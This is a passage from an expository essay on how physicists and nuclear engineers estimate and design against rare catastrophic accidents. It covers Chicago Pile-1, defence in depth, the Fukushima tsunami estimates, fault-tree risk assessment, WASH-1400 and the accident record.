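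A second version of the objection is that the reasoning would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer, as Pascal's critics did, that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. The formula is therefore useful only for scenarios already judged plausible. Strangelets and stable black holes narrowly met this condition, because physicists had described mechanisms for them that did not obviously contradict known laws.

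When a report gives a moderate probability, doubt about its argument could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. But if a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true figure can be only slightly lower and could be much higher, so doubt should raise the estimate. If a report describes a disaster as almost certain, the same doubt should make readers less alarmed.

The reasoning applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that its authors are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In their example, a report gives one in a billion and they raise it to one in a million. Averaging the two gives

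0.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−7</sup>

which is still 100 times the original figure. Heavy scepticism about the method reduces its effect only tenfold.

Very small probabilities can be reliable. A lottery operator can trust a one in ten million chance of winning, because the odds follow from the rules of the game and thousands of draws confirm them. A collider has no such record. Ord and colleagues suggest having other people repeat the calculations, and dividing the work between a team that assesses the risk and a team that tries to show the danger is real. Kent also recommended using two such teams, and by his account analysts of other large disasters often do so. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. This is possible for a nuclear power station, where a probabilistic risk assessment (an estimate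 of accident frequency built up from the failure rates of parts) also implies how often pumps and valves should break. A collider's risk model can't be checked this way, because there are no minor strangelet accidents to count.

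## How nuclear engineers design against accidents they cannot predict

Bethe argued that no bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody could rule out reactor accidents in the same way. Early reactor designers also had no accident record from which to estimate the odds, yet they had to choose precautions, beginning with the world's first reactor.

### Chicago Pile-1

In late 1942 Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. They stacked about 330 tonnes of graphite with 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide. The American Physical Society notes that the pile had no radiation shielding or cooling system.

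The behaviour of such a pile depends on its multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. If *k* is below 1, a stray neutron starts a chain that dies out, and the average number of neutrons in the chain is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

This is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99, so the radiation levels off at a higher level as *k* gets closer to 1. If *k* is above 1, the radiation keeps rising until something stops it.

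Fermi could therefore test his theory before the pile became dangerous. On 2 December the physicist George Weil pulled out a neutron-absorbing cadmium rod six inches or a foot at a time. After each step the team waited for the radiation to level off, and Fermi checked the level against his calculations. Albert Wattenberg, a team member quoted in Time, recalled that it matched Fermi's expectation every time. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946), written after consulting several of the scientists, gives a similar account. Both accounts rely on memories of a success, so "every time" may be a slight exaggeration. But the procedure was sound, because it would have revealed a wrong prediction while the pile still could not sustain a reaction.

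The team also had several ways to stop the pile, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*. One safety rod would drop in automatically if the radiation rose too high. Another hung from a rope tied to the balcony, where Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut it with an axe. A three-man "suicide squad" waited to douse the pile with liquid. Hilberry later said he "felt silly as hell", since everyone knew the science was right. The automatic rod did drop that morning, but only because someone had set its trigger too low, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. Fermi sent everyone to lunch, and the false positive did little harm.

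The operators of Chicago Pile-1 had time to act because of *delayed neutrons*. About 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from fission emerge late, some by more than a minute. While *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is between 1 and about 1.0065, the reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, so it grows slowly. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, Fermi raised *k* to 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes.

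Above 1.0065 the reaction no longer has to wait. McCullough, Mills and Teller, in *The safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a conference paper from the 1950s, show how fast it then grows. In a large reactor of this general type, one generation of neutrons follows another in about a thousandth of a second. If *k* is 0.01 above the limit, the time in which the power grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) is

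0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1 seconds

The power grows about 1,000-fold in seven of these intervals, or 0.7 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to swing an axe. The axe and the suicide squad were therefore useful only if Fermi was right about delayed neutrons and stayed well below the limit.

The decision to run the experiment in a city is harder to defend. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had ordered a building for it outside Chicago, but construction fell behind. Compton did not ask the university's president for permission, because he thought the president would have to refuse and that refusal would be the wrong answer. Fermi gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely, according to the Nuclear Museum. But his checks had tested his theory only at low levels of radiation, so they could have missed an unknown effect that raised *k* at higher levels.

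On the other hand, the pile had never run at high power, so it contained almost none of the radioactive waste that makes an accident at a working reactor dangerous. Delay might also have helped Germany get the bomb first. Fermi handled the physics cautiously, but only the war could excuse Compton's decision to risk the safety of people who knew nothing about the experiment.

### Choosing an accident to design for

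Power stations would be much more dangerous. McCullough, who chaired the US government's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and his co-authors calculated that a 60-megawatt station would make about 100 kilograms of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split nuclei, in a year. That was enough to bring a layer of air one kilometre deep and 1,000 kilometres square up to the safety limit. Fission products also keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor can melt even after its operators have shut it down.

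A reactor accident could do so much harm that engineers could not wait to learn from one. McCullough and colleagues thought that absolute safety was impossible, since any system "can be defeated by a great enough fool", and aimed instead for an "acceptable calculated risk". They held that workers accept the danger knowingly but that designers have a moral obligation to protect neighbours, which implies that Chicago Pile-1 should not have been built in a city.

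The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, came to rely on the *design-basis accident*, an accident that a plant must be built to withstand whatever its estimated probability. Designers assume it happens, calculate the consequences pessimistically, and add protection until the public's radiation dose is within a set limit. *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a history from the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that nobody expects such an accident during a plant's life. Anything worse is a "severe accident", and for decades regulators mostly tried to make those unlikely instead of requiring plants to cope with them.

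The AEC's 1962 rule for choosing sites is an early example. Applicants had to assume that much of the core melted and instantly released all its noble gases, half its iodine and 1 per cent of its solids into the containment building, the sealed shell around the reactor. They could also assume that the containment would hold, so the calculation was a good bounding argument about the fuel but not about the building. The AEC had already approved a reactor at Indian Point, 30 miles from New York City, which was a sign of its confidence in containment, according to a book review published by the American Nuclear Society.

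Designers also had to allow for safety equipment that did not work. Under the *single-failure criterion*, a safety system must still do its job after any one of its parts fails, which usually means installing a spare. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that by 1967 the AEC's draft rules applied the criterion to emergency power and cooling. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a ship, which is less likely to lose all power with four fairly reliable engines than with one excellent engine. Using different types of engine makes the ship safer still, because they are less likely to fail for the same reason.

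*Defence in depth* extends this idea to the whole plant, with several independent layers of protection. The name comes from the trench systems of the First World War, according to NRC's *Defense in Depth*. In 1967 the AEC official Clifford Beck described three lines of defence:

- careful design, construction and operation, so that accidents seldom start;
- systems that keep a fault from growing, such as shutdown devices, emergency power and emergency cooling;
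- systems that limit the harm if radioactive material escapes from the reactor, such as the containment building.

Engineers can build these layers without knowing which accident will happen. Drouin and colleagues conclude that the layers are meant to keep the risk acceptably low "regardless of lack of knowledge". But they found almost no guidance on how much defence in depth is enough. Engineers can test whether a pump starts, but they have no test that shows three lines of defence are sufficient and two are not.

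### A worst case without a probability

In the 1950s, Congress was considering a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and wanted to know how bad one could be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responded with WASH-740, a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory. In its worst case, a reactor lost its coolant, and the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. WASH-740 estimated that this would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage. Experts polled by the AEC thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability.

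This was consistent with good scientific practice because readers could tell the pessimistic calculation from the expert opinion. But the study did not show Congress whether reactors were safe enough. It helped estimate *M* in the threshold formula, the loss from missing a hazard, but gave no reliable value for *p*, the probability. Many people remembered only the estimated deaths, and *Time* later wrote that the study had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument.

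The AEC handled the next estimate less well. Brookhaven repeated the study in 1965 for the larger reactors that companies were then planning. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new worst case as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. Wellock reports that the AEC tried and failed to find a credible probability for these results, and did not publish them. The AEC withheld this evidence because it was alarming, whereas critics accuse precautionary assessors of counting only the alarming evidence.

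### Emergency cooling on trial

In 1966 the AEC's advisers realised that if a large reactor lost its cooling, the molten core might burn through the steel vessel and then breach the containment building. People called this the "China syndrome", after a joke about where the core would end up. Cooling and containment were therefore not independent, since losing the first could destroy the second.

General Electric proposed making the emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt. Beck objected that the company undervalued "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". The AEC still required a containment but largely accepted the industry's argument. Its 1965 draft rules had required a containment that would survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". The AEC also shifted its research from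 molten cores to emergency cooling.

The safety of large reactors now depended heavily on whether water would reach a hot core after a pipe broke. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested this on a small, electrically heated model, and most of the emergency cooling water escaped through the break. The model was crude, and a real reactor might have behaved differently. The Atomic Energy Commission issued interim criteria for emergency cooling and opened public hearings on them in January 1972.

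In written testimony, AEC staff argued that defence in depth could protect people "with a high degree of assurance, though not perfectly", and that designers needed several lines of defence because each would have flaws. Opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. According to Wellock, the agency came across as a promoter of nuclear power with little commitment to safety.

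The final rules, adopted at the end of 1973, were somewhat stricter. They lowered the maximum temperature of the fuel's metal cladding from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Companies also had to assume 20 per cent more leftover heat than the standard figures gave. In later, larger tests with a nuclear core, the fuel stayed cooler than such calculations predicted. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to accept realistic calculations if companies also accounted for the uncertainty.

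How hot the cladding gets is a scientific question, which engineers answered by prediction, test and revision. Deciding which accidents are "credible" also involves policy, because the word, like Fermi's "remote", implies a judgment about which chances are small enough to ignore. That judgment is explicit in an early set of siting principles in the NRC's files, under which everyone off site should have "a reasonably good chance of not being seriously hurt" after a credible accident, and even the worst possible accident should not kill a catastrophic number of people. Experiments cannot establish what counts as "reasonably good" or "catastrophic".

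Hansson's rules allow values to set such limits, as long as nobody treats the limit as evidence. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, treated a limit as evidence when it called research into extreme accidents unnecessary because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

### The tsunami at Fukushima

A design basis protects a plant only if the accident chosen is bad enough. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) based its first tsunami estimate for the Fukushima Daiichi plant on a wave from Chile that had reached a port 50 kilometres from the plant in 1960. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) notes that the company gave the height as 3.122 metres, and that such millimetre precision would be impossible even today. TEPCO also lowered the coastal cliff from about 30 metres to 10, partly to make it easier to pump seawater to the reactors.

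The estimate rose over the years. The figures below come from the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 study, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. Heights are measured from the local reference level. The ground around the four worst-flooded reactors was at 10 metres.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' standard method | 5.7 m |
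| 2008 | Trial calculation using a tsunami of the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima | up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | The standard method with newer data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 m, reaching 15.5 m on the site |

The estimates differ mainly because of one assumption. The standard method placed no large earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench facing the plant, because there was no record of one there. A government earthquake research body thought a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. To see what this would mean for the plant, TEPCO moved a model of an 1896 earthquake from farther north to the trench off Fukushima and got an estimate of 15.7 metres.

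TEPCO raised some pumps to suit the standard estimates but took no interim measures against the higher ones. It asked the civil engineers to review their method and searched the coast for sediment from the tsunami of 869. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a chronology from after the accident, describes the matter as still "under consideration" in March 2011. The company briefed the regulator on 7 March, four days before the tsunami.

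TEPCO's reasons sounded scientific. There was no record of a large earthquake off Fukushima, experts agreed on the standard method, and the older tsunami needed more study. These were fair reasons to keep the higher estimate out of Hansson's corpus of settled science, but poor ones to leave the plant as it was, since the company could have waterproofed rooms or moved a generator uphill while the research continued. The IAEA similarly concludes that operators should take interim measures when new estimates exceed the old ones.

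On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the emergency generators started. The tsunami then disabled 12 of the 13 generators, many of which were in basements. Spare generators protect against a breakdown in one machine, but a single flood could reach nearly all of them. Three reactors lost their cooling, and their cores melted.

A safety margin for flooding might have helped. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that nuclear standards multiply the expected ground shaking by 1.5, and wonder why TEPCO had no similar margin for flooding, which is harder to predict. Flooding also needs a larger margin because a small rise in water that was harmless just below the level of the generators can stop them all.

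Hindsight makes it easy to judge TEPCO too harshly. The 15.7-metre estimate was close partly by luck, because it assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.3. The real one was 9.0, which releases about 11 times as much energy, and several of its waves reached the plant at almost the same time. Most Japanese scientists had thought the trench could not produce a magnitude 9 earthquake. But the IAEA notes that larger earthquakes had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, both on the same belt around the Pacific. When local records were short, international practice was to look at similar places elsewhere, assume an earthquake larger than any on record, and place it as close to the site as possible.

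Onagawa was one of two other plants on the same coast that did better. It was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres. In 1968 its planners had estimated that a tsunami would reach only 3 metres, but they knew that large tsunamis of unknown height had struck in 869 and 1611, so they built the plant 14.8 metres above sea level. The comparison is a little unfair to TEPCO, because Onagawa is in a region of narrow inlets that amplify tsunamis, and people there remembered some terrible ones.

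Tokai Daini, south of Fukushima, is a better comparison. After the local government published a new tsunami scenario in 2007, the plant's operator recalculated the risk and decided to build a higher wall around its seawater pumps. Workers finished the wall on 9 March 2011. Two days later the tsunami reached 5.4 metres there, and two of the plant's three emergency generators kept working. The operator had acted when its estimate changed, even though it had not predicted the 2011 earthquake. According to International House of Japan (2026), an American industry review suggested that TEPCO might also have coped better if its staff had been more used to challenging assumptions.

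After the Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required American plants to keep extra equipment, including portable pumps and generators, for emergencies beyond the design basis. This equipment can cool a reactor whatever cut off the power, so engineers do not have to predict the cause, but they still have to decide how high to store the equipment to protect it from flooding.

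## How nuclear engineers estimate the odds of an accident

Engineers have to decide how many layers of protection a nuclear plant needs. Whether it needs a third pump, for example, depends on how often the first two will fail together. Too few power reactors have melted down for engineers to estimate this by counting accidents, so they use *probabilistic risk assessment* to calculate it from smaller failures, which happen often enough to count.

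### Event trees and fault trees

An analyst starts with a list of initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power. For each one she draws an event tree, which runs forward in time and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. In one possible path, a pipe breaks, the reactor shuts down, emergency cooling fails, and the containment building holds.

To get the probability of each branch, the engineer draws a fault tree, which traces a failure such as "no cooling water" back to its possible causes. If any one cause is enough, she can add the probabilities, as long as they are small. If several independent things must all go wrong, she multiplies their probabilities.

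Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in 1,000 years on average, and either of two emergency pumps can then keep the core cool. Each pump fails 1 time in 100. That figure may itself be a sum: in every 1,000 attempts, the motor fails to start four times, a valve sticks three times, and a worker has left a valve shut three times. If the pumps fail independently, the plant will lose all cooling with a frequency of

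1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million per year

Nobody could check this result by watching the plant, but engineers can check the figure for each pump against test and maintenance records.

### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the probabilities is the weak step, because both pumps may have the same manufacturing defect or depend on the same cable, or the same careless technician may have serviced them. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several parts that should back each other up, as the tsunami disabled the generators at Fukushima.

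Suppose a tenth of pump failures have a common cause that disables both pumps. The chance of such a failure is then a tenth of 1 in 100, or 0.001. Each pump also fails on its own with a probability of 0.009, so the chance that both do so by coincidence is 0.009², or about 0.00008. The total is about 0.00108, and multiplying by 1 in 1,000 gives about 1 in a million per year. The risk is about 11 times as high as before, although each pump is just as reliable.

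If the failures were independent, a third identical pump would make the plant 100 times safer. But if the common cause disables all three pumps, the third one reduces the risk by only about 7 per cent. Replacing one of the original two with a different type of pump would help much more. If only 1 per cent of failures then had a common cause, the risk would fall to about 2 in 10 million.

BINUS University's *History of Risk Assessment* (2020) lists a 1975 model by Fleming among the early methods for handling common-cause failures. The shared fraction is hard to measure because these failures are rare, but in this example it matters more than anything else about the pumps.

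In the late 1960s, American regulators and manufacturers argued about how often a reactor's shutdown system would fail. Routine disturbances forced a typical reactor to shut down about once a year. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the regulators' advisory committee, estimated that the system would fail once in 1,000 attempts, allowing for electrical fires and shared defects. One such defect had disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. General Electric put the odds of an accident in which the reactor failed to shut down at less than one in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, called this "nonsense" and complained of "fake probabilities".

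Figures like General Electric's are easy to produce, since multiplying five independent chances of 1 in 1,000 gives one in a quadrillion. Such figures are not credible, because a mistake in the reasoning, such as overlooking a single fault that could cause several failures at once, is far more likely than that.

### Farmer's curve

The AEC had already found that estimates for whole plants varied enormously. For its unpublished 1965 update of WASH-740, a contractor used the few operating records to conclude that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At that upper limit, 1,000 reactors would have an average of two major accidents a year. A second estimate, based partly on judgment, put the probability between 10<sup>−8</sup> and 10<sup>−16</sup> per reactor-year. Even the higher figure meant an average of one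 accident in 100 million reactor-years. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless.

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, proposed using such numbers to assess the whole range of possible accidents. He thought the list of design-basis accidents was arbitrary, since a plant had to withstand any accident on it but not one slightly worse. He plotted the frequency of accidents against the amount of radioactive iodine they would release, and drew a line showing the highest acceptable frequency for each size of release.

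Farmer's graph has a line that limits how often a radioactive release of each size may occur. A line that treated all harm equally would allow a release ten times as large one-tenth as often. Farmer required large releases to be rarer than that because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. The graph separates the engineer's estimate of frequency, which is a scientific claim that may be wrong, from the slope of the line, which is a value judgment. One technical flaw is that the line limits each accident separately, so an analyst could get a dangerous plant approved by splitting one accident into ten variants, each a tenth as likely.

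### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the odds and consequences of accidents at American plants. The agency wanted a reassuring answer. Its general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740, and one commissioner, James Ramey, said he was against it if it showed even one death. Rasmussen warned that the result would be imprecise. But in May 1973, before he had done much work on fault trees, he told the commissioners that the chance of a core melt with serious health effects was about one in a million per year.

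The work took Rasmussen's team of 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The final report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. This was 50 times the one-in-a-million chance officials had assumed. The largest contributions came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had spent years arguing about. The team's sponsors had wanted a different answer, which is some evidence that the method could correct its users' beliefs.

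The estimated consequences were more welcome to the AEC. The team expected the typical core melt to kill nobody. According to the executive summary, 100 reactors together had a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing 1,000 or more Americans, about the same as meteorites.

This comparison was misleading because it included only deaths soon after the accident. In the same summary, the team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year could cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or thousands in total. The team also compared the reactor figures with the risks of fires and plane crashes, which statisticians knew from long records. It admitted that nobody could prove it had considered every accident, but thought it probably hadn't missed one that would change the overall risk much.

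### The Lewis review

After two years of controversy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. His group of seven included both critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that the margins of error were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at about a factor of five in either direction.

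The trouble came partly from a lack of data on how often components fail and partly from bad statistics. The group also objected to how Rasmussen's team treated common-cause failures. When the team did not know how strongly two failures were linked, it often took the geometric mean of the two extremes. For the pumps in the example, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent and 1 in 100 if they always fail together. The geometric mean, 1 in 1,000, is a convenient compromise, but nothing about the pumps makes it likely to be true.

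Other errors had made the estimate too high. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned the cables of many safety systems, but the operators improvised and kept the cores cool. Rasmussen's team had not given operators credit for such improvisation because the team could not quantify it. The reviewers could not tell whether such pessimistic errors outweighed the optimistic ones.

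They also doubted the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. More generally, they thought no one could draw a complete set of trees, so any such calculation would always be open to revision.

Lewis and colleagues defended the use of expert judgment where data were lacking. They pointed out that the final betting odds on horses, which are purely subjective, match race results remarkably well in the long run. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks subjective probabilities are worthless. But an analyst who misjudges the odds of a core melt may never find out, whereas gamblers learn the result of every race within minutes and lose money if they are wrong.

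The group concluded that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. Frank von Hippel, a member, doubted in a footnote that anyone could apply it well enough to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

The industry thought the reviewers had been too agnostic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the figures in WASH-1400 were most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But it agreed that the margins of error were too narrow, and estimated the shortfall at a factor of 13.

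In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and accepted the group's criticism of the absolute risk figures. Tom Murley, a staff member who had worked with Rasmussen, recalled that the decision had a "chilling effect".

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radiation was released.

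The accident combined a small leak with human error, two of the main dangers Rasmussen's team had identified. Six months earlier, Lewis's group had complained that the NRC was neglecting both in its research and regulation. Official inquiries now recommended wider use of risk assessment, although the method had been dead "for two months", as Wellock (2011) writes in *The Reactor Safety Study*. By 1982 the NRC was using it to review licences, design new rules and decide what to inspect.

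The accident supported the team's ranking of dangers better than it supported the estimate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Lewis's group had counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors. Even if the total had reached 400 by the time of the accident, the estimate implied only a 2 per cent chance of a core melt by then. The accident could have been bad luck, but it did not support the industry's claim that the estimate was 12 times too high.

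### Setting a numerical goal

Three Mile Island also led the NRC to state how much risk it would accept. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the first full proposal, which the agency's advisory committee made in 1980. The committee suggested that large-scale melting of the fuel should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. It doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with confidence, because of earthquakes, sabotage and other causes of multiple failures. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melted core would release a lot of radiation, so that a plant could not rely entirely on preventing accidents.

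The committee described setting such limits as a mainly social and political task. Like Farmer, it gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that caused 100 early deaths would count as 100<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 250 deaths. The committee also suggested that a company should have to spend up to $1 million on further improvements for each delayed cancer death they would prevent, and up to $5 million for each early death.

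The NRC's final policy of 1986 set safety goals relative to the other risks people face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, and a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of fatal cancer. In WASH-1400's figures, about 1 American in 1,600 died in an accident each year, so the first goal would allow an annual risk of about 1 in 1.6 million. The frequency of 1 in 10,000 remained as a supporting target for core damage. In 2000 the NRC declined to make preventing core damage a safety goal in itself, and said that its safety goals were not limits.

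Risk assessment has since become more important. Under the older licensing rules, it mostly supplemented other kinds of analysis. Under Part 53, a new set of rules that the NRC issued in March 2026, it is central to deciding which equipment matters for safety, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). But the Breakthrough Institute complains in *Part 53* that the rules still contain no single standard for what is safe enough.

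Low targets are very hard to verify. If accidents happen at a rate *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* reactor-years is

*e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>

If accidents happen at a rate of *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* reactor-years falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, the industry would therefore need about 30,000 reactor-years without any core damage. In the early 1970s AEC staff had an informal target of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year for any one type of major accident. Confirming that would take 30 million reactor-years, or about 72,000 years with the number of reactors now operating.

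### Predictions and experience

By January 2026 the world's power reactors had accumulated 20,551 reactor-years of operation, according to the IAEA. Three accidents in that time severely damaged the cores of large power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. They destroyed five reactors in all, because three melted at Fukushima. Some smaller reactors on the IAEA's list also partially melted, including Enrico Fermi near Detroit, Lucens in Switzerland and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France.

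| What counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The three large accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,900 |
| Reactors destroyed in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Those five reactors and the four partial melts above | 9 | 1 in 2,300 |

All three rates are higher than the 1 in 20,000 in WASH-1400, but this does not prove that the estimate was wrong. At 1 in 20,000, about one accident would be expected in 20,551 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more is about 9 per cent. With so few events, the rate is uncertain even if we count three accidents, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 2,300. Counting the five reactors as separate events would make the estimate look much worse, since the chance of five or more accidents is only 0.4 per cent, but a single tsunami destroyed three of them.

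The reactor designs also differ. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor with a graphite core and no comparable containment. Analysts have good reason to leave Chernobyl out, but they should then also leave out the years that such reactors ran safely. Likewise, if they count the operating years of small prototypes such as Lucens, they should count the prototypes' accidents.

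Defenders of nuclear power can add that the record covers only the past. Engineers have changed their plants after every major accident, and Rasmussen's team warned against applying its figure to the 1,000 reactors then expected by 2000, because it thought later reactors would be safer. But ageing could make reactors less safe. An older report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticised risk studies for assuming that ageing does no damage, that the steel vessel around the core cannot fail, and that workers make fewer mistakes than they do.

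The accident record is enough to reject some claims. If WASH-1400 had been 12 times too pessimistic, the true rate would be 1 in 240,000, and the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 1 in 10,000. Even excluding Chernobyl, the chance of at least two would be about 1 in 300. The record fits the American target of 1 in 10,000 much better, since that rate implies about two accidents so far. But at that rate, today's 415 reactors would have an accident about every 24 years, which many people would not consider safe enough.

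Operators now often calculate accident rates of 1 in 100,000 or lower for their own plants. These figures may be right, but today's reactors would have to run for about 720 years without an accident to confirm even a rate of 1 in 100,000.

### Whether the numbers are scientific findings

Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher who has long criticised nuclear risk assessment, argued in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that analysts present expert opinion as if it were measurement. Among her examples, she cites Dutch researchers who compared WASH-1400 with operating records for seven kinds of failure in safety systems. For each kind, Rasmussen's team had given a range that it was 90 per cent sure contained the true value. All seven observed values fell outside their ranges, though on average fewer than one should have. This supports what Lewis's group had concluded about the margins of error.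 It is also more damaging than the count of core melts, because system failures are common enough to provide a fair test.

The sociologist John Downer objects to how experts defend their risk calculations after an accident. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), he describes four defences: the accident was compatible with the estimate, the failed estimate has no bearing on other plants, people broke the rules the estimate assumed they would follow, or engineers have since corrected the mistake. Any of these may be true, and the second is largely true of Chernobyl. But if experts can always find one that fits, no accident will count against their calculations. The complaint that nobody can refute a precautionary warning can therefore apply to reassurances too. Analysts could answer it by stating in advance which accidents would show they were wrong.

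Many practitioners reply that other parts of the calculation were always more useful than the total. Before finishing its study, Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor was a problem with check valves, which are supposed to let water flow in only one direction. The problem had been dealt with in the affected reactors by the time of the Lewis review. The engineers needed to know only that this problem was worse than the others, not whether the overall risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000, and an error that raises every estimate by the same factor does not change their order. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes another use, which is judging the seriousness of faults that inspectors find, such as a broken emergency pump.

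This is a strong defence of the method, but it does not justify every use of the numbers. An official deciding whether to allow a reactor near a city needs the actual probability to compare with a threshold, and a ranking of valves and pumps does not provide one. Rankings can also be wrong, because errors seldom affect every estimate equally. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, compares calculations that plant operators and the NRC made for the same five faults. None of the pairs agreed within a factor of ten, and in one case the NRC's figure was 800 times the operator's. Five serious faults are not enough evidence for his conclusion that both sets of numbers are meaningless, especially as operators have a reason to prefer low figures. But an error of that size could easily move a fault from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

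A danger that analysts leave out does not appear in the ranking. An analyst at Fukushima who accepted the standard tsunami estimate would have had little reason to worry about flooded generators, even if she had studied the pumps carefully. The NRC combines its calculations with engineering judgment, so it can still require protection against a failure whose calculated risk looks negligible.

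## The assumption that every dose of radiation does harm

To estimate the harm from a reactor accident, an analyst has to know how many cancers will result when many people each receive a small dose of radiation. The same question arises for the routine exposure of reactor workers, hospital staff and people who live near a nuclear plant. Nobody has managed to measure this directly, so regulators use the *linear no-threshold model* (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe dose. Critics regard LNT as a cautious policy treated as science, so it is a good test of whether a cautious default can be scientific.

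### From high doses to low ones

Scientists measure radiation dose in sieverts, a unit that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. American regulators use the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert. A chest X-ray gives about 0.1 millisieverts (mSv). The American limit is 1 mSv a year for members of the public and 50 mSv a year for radiation workers.

Very large doses of radiation kill enough cells to injure the skin and other tissues. These injuries appear only above a threshold that researchers can find, so a regulator can set a limit below it and expect no such injuries. With cancer, a higher dose makes the disease more likely but no more severe, and nobody has established a dose below which the extra risk disappears.

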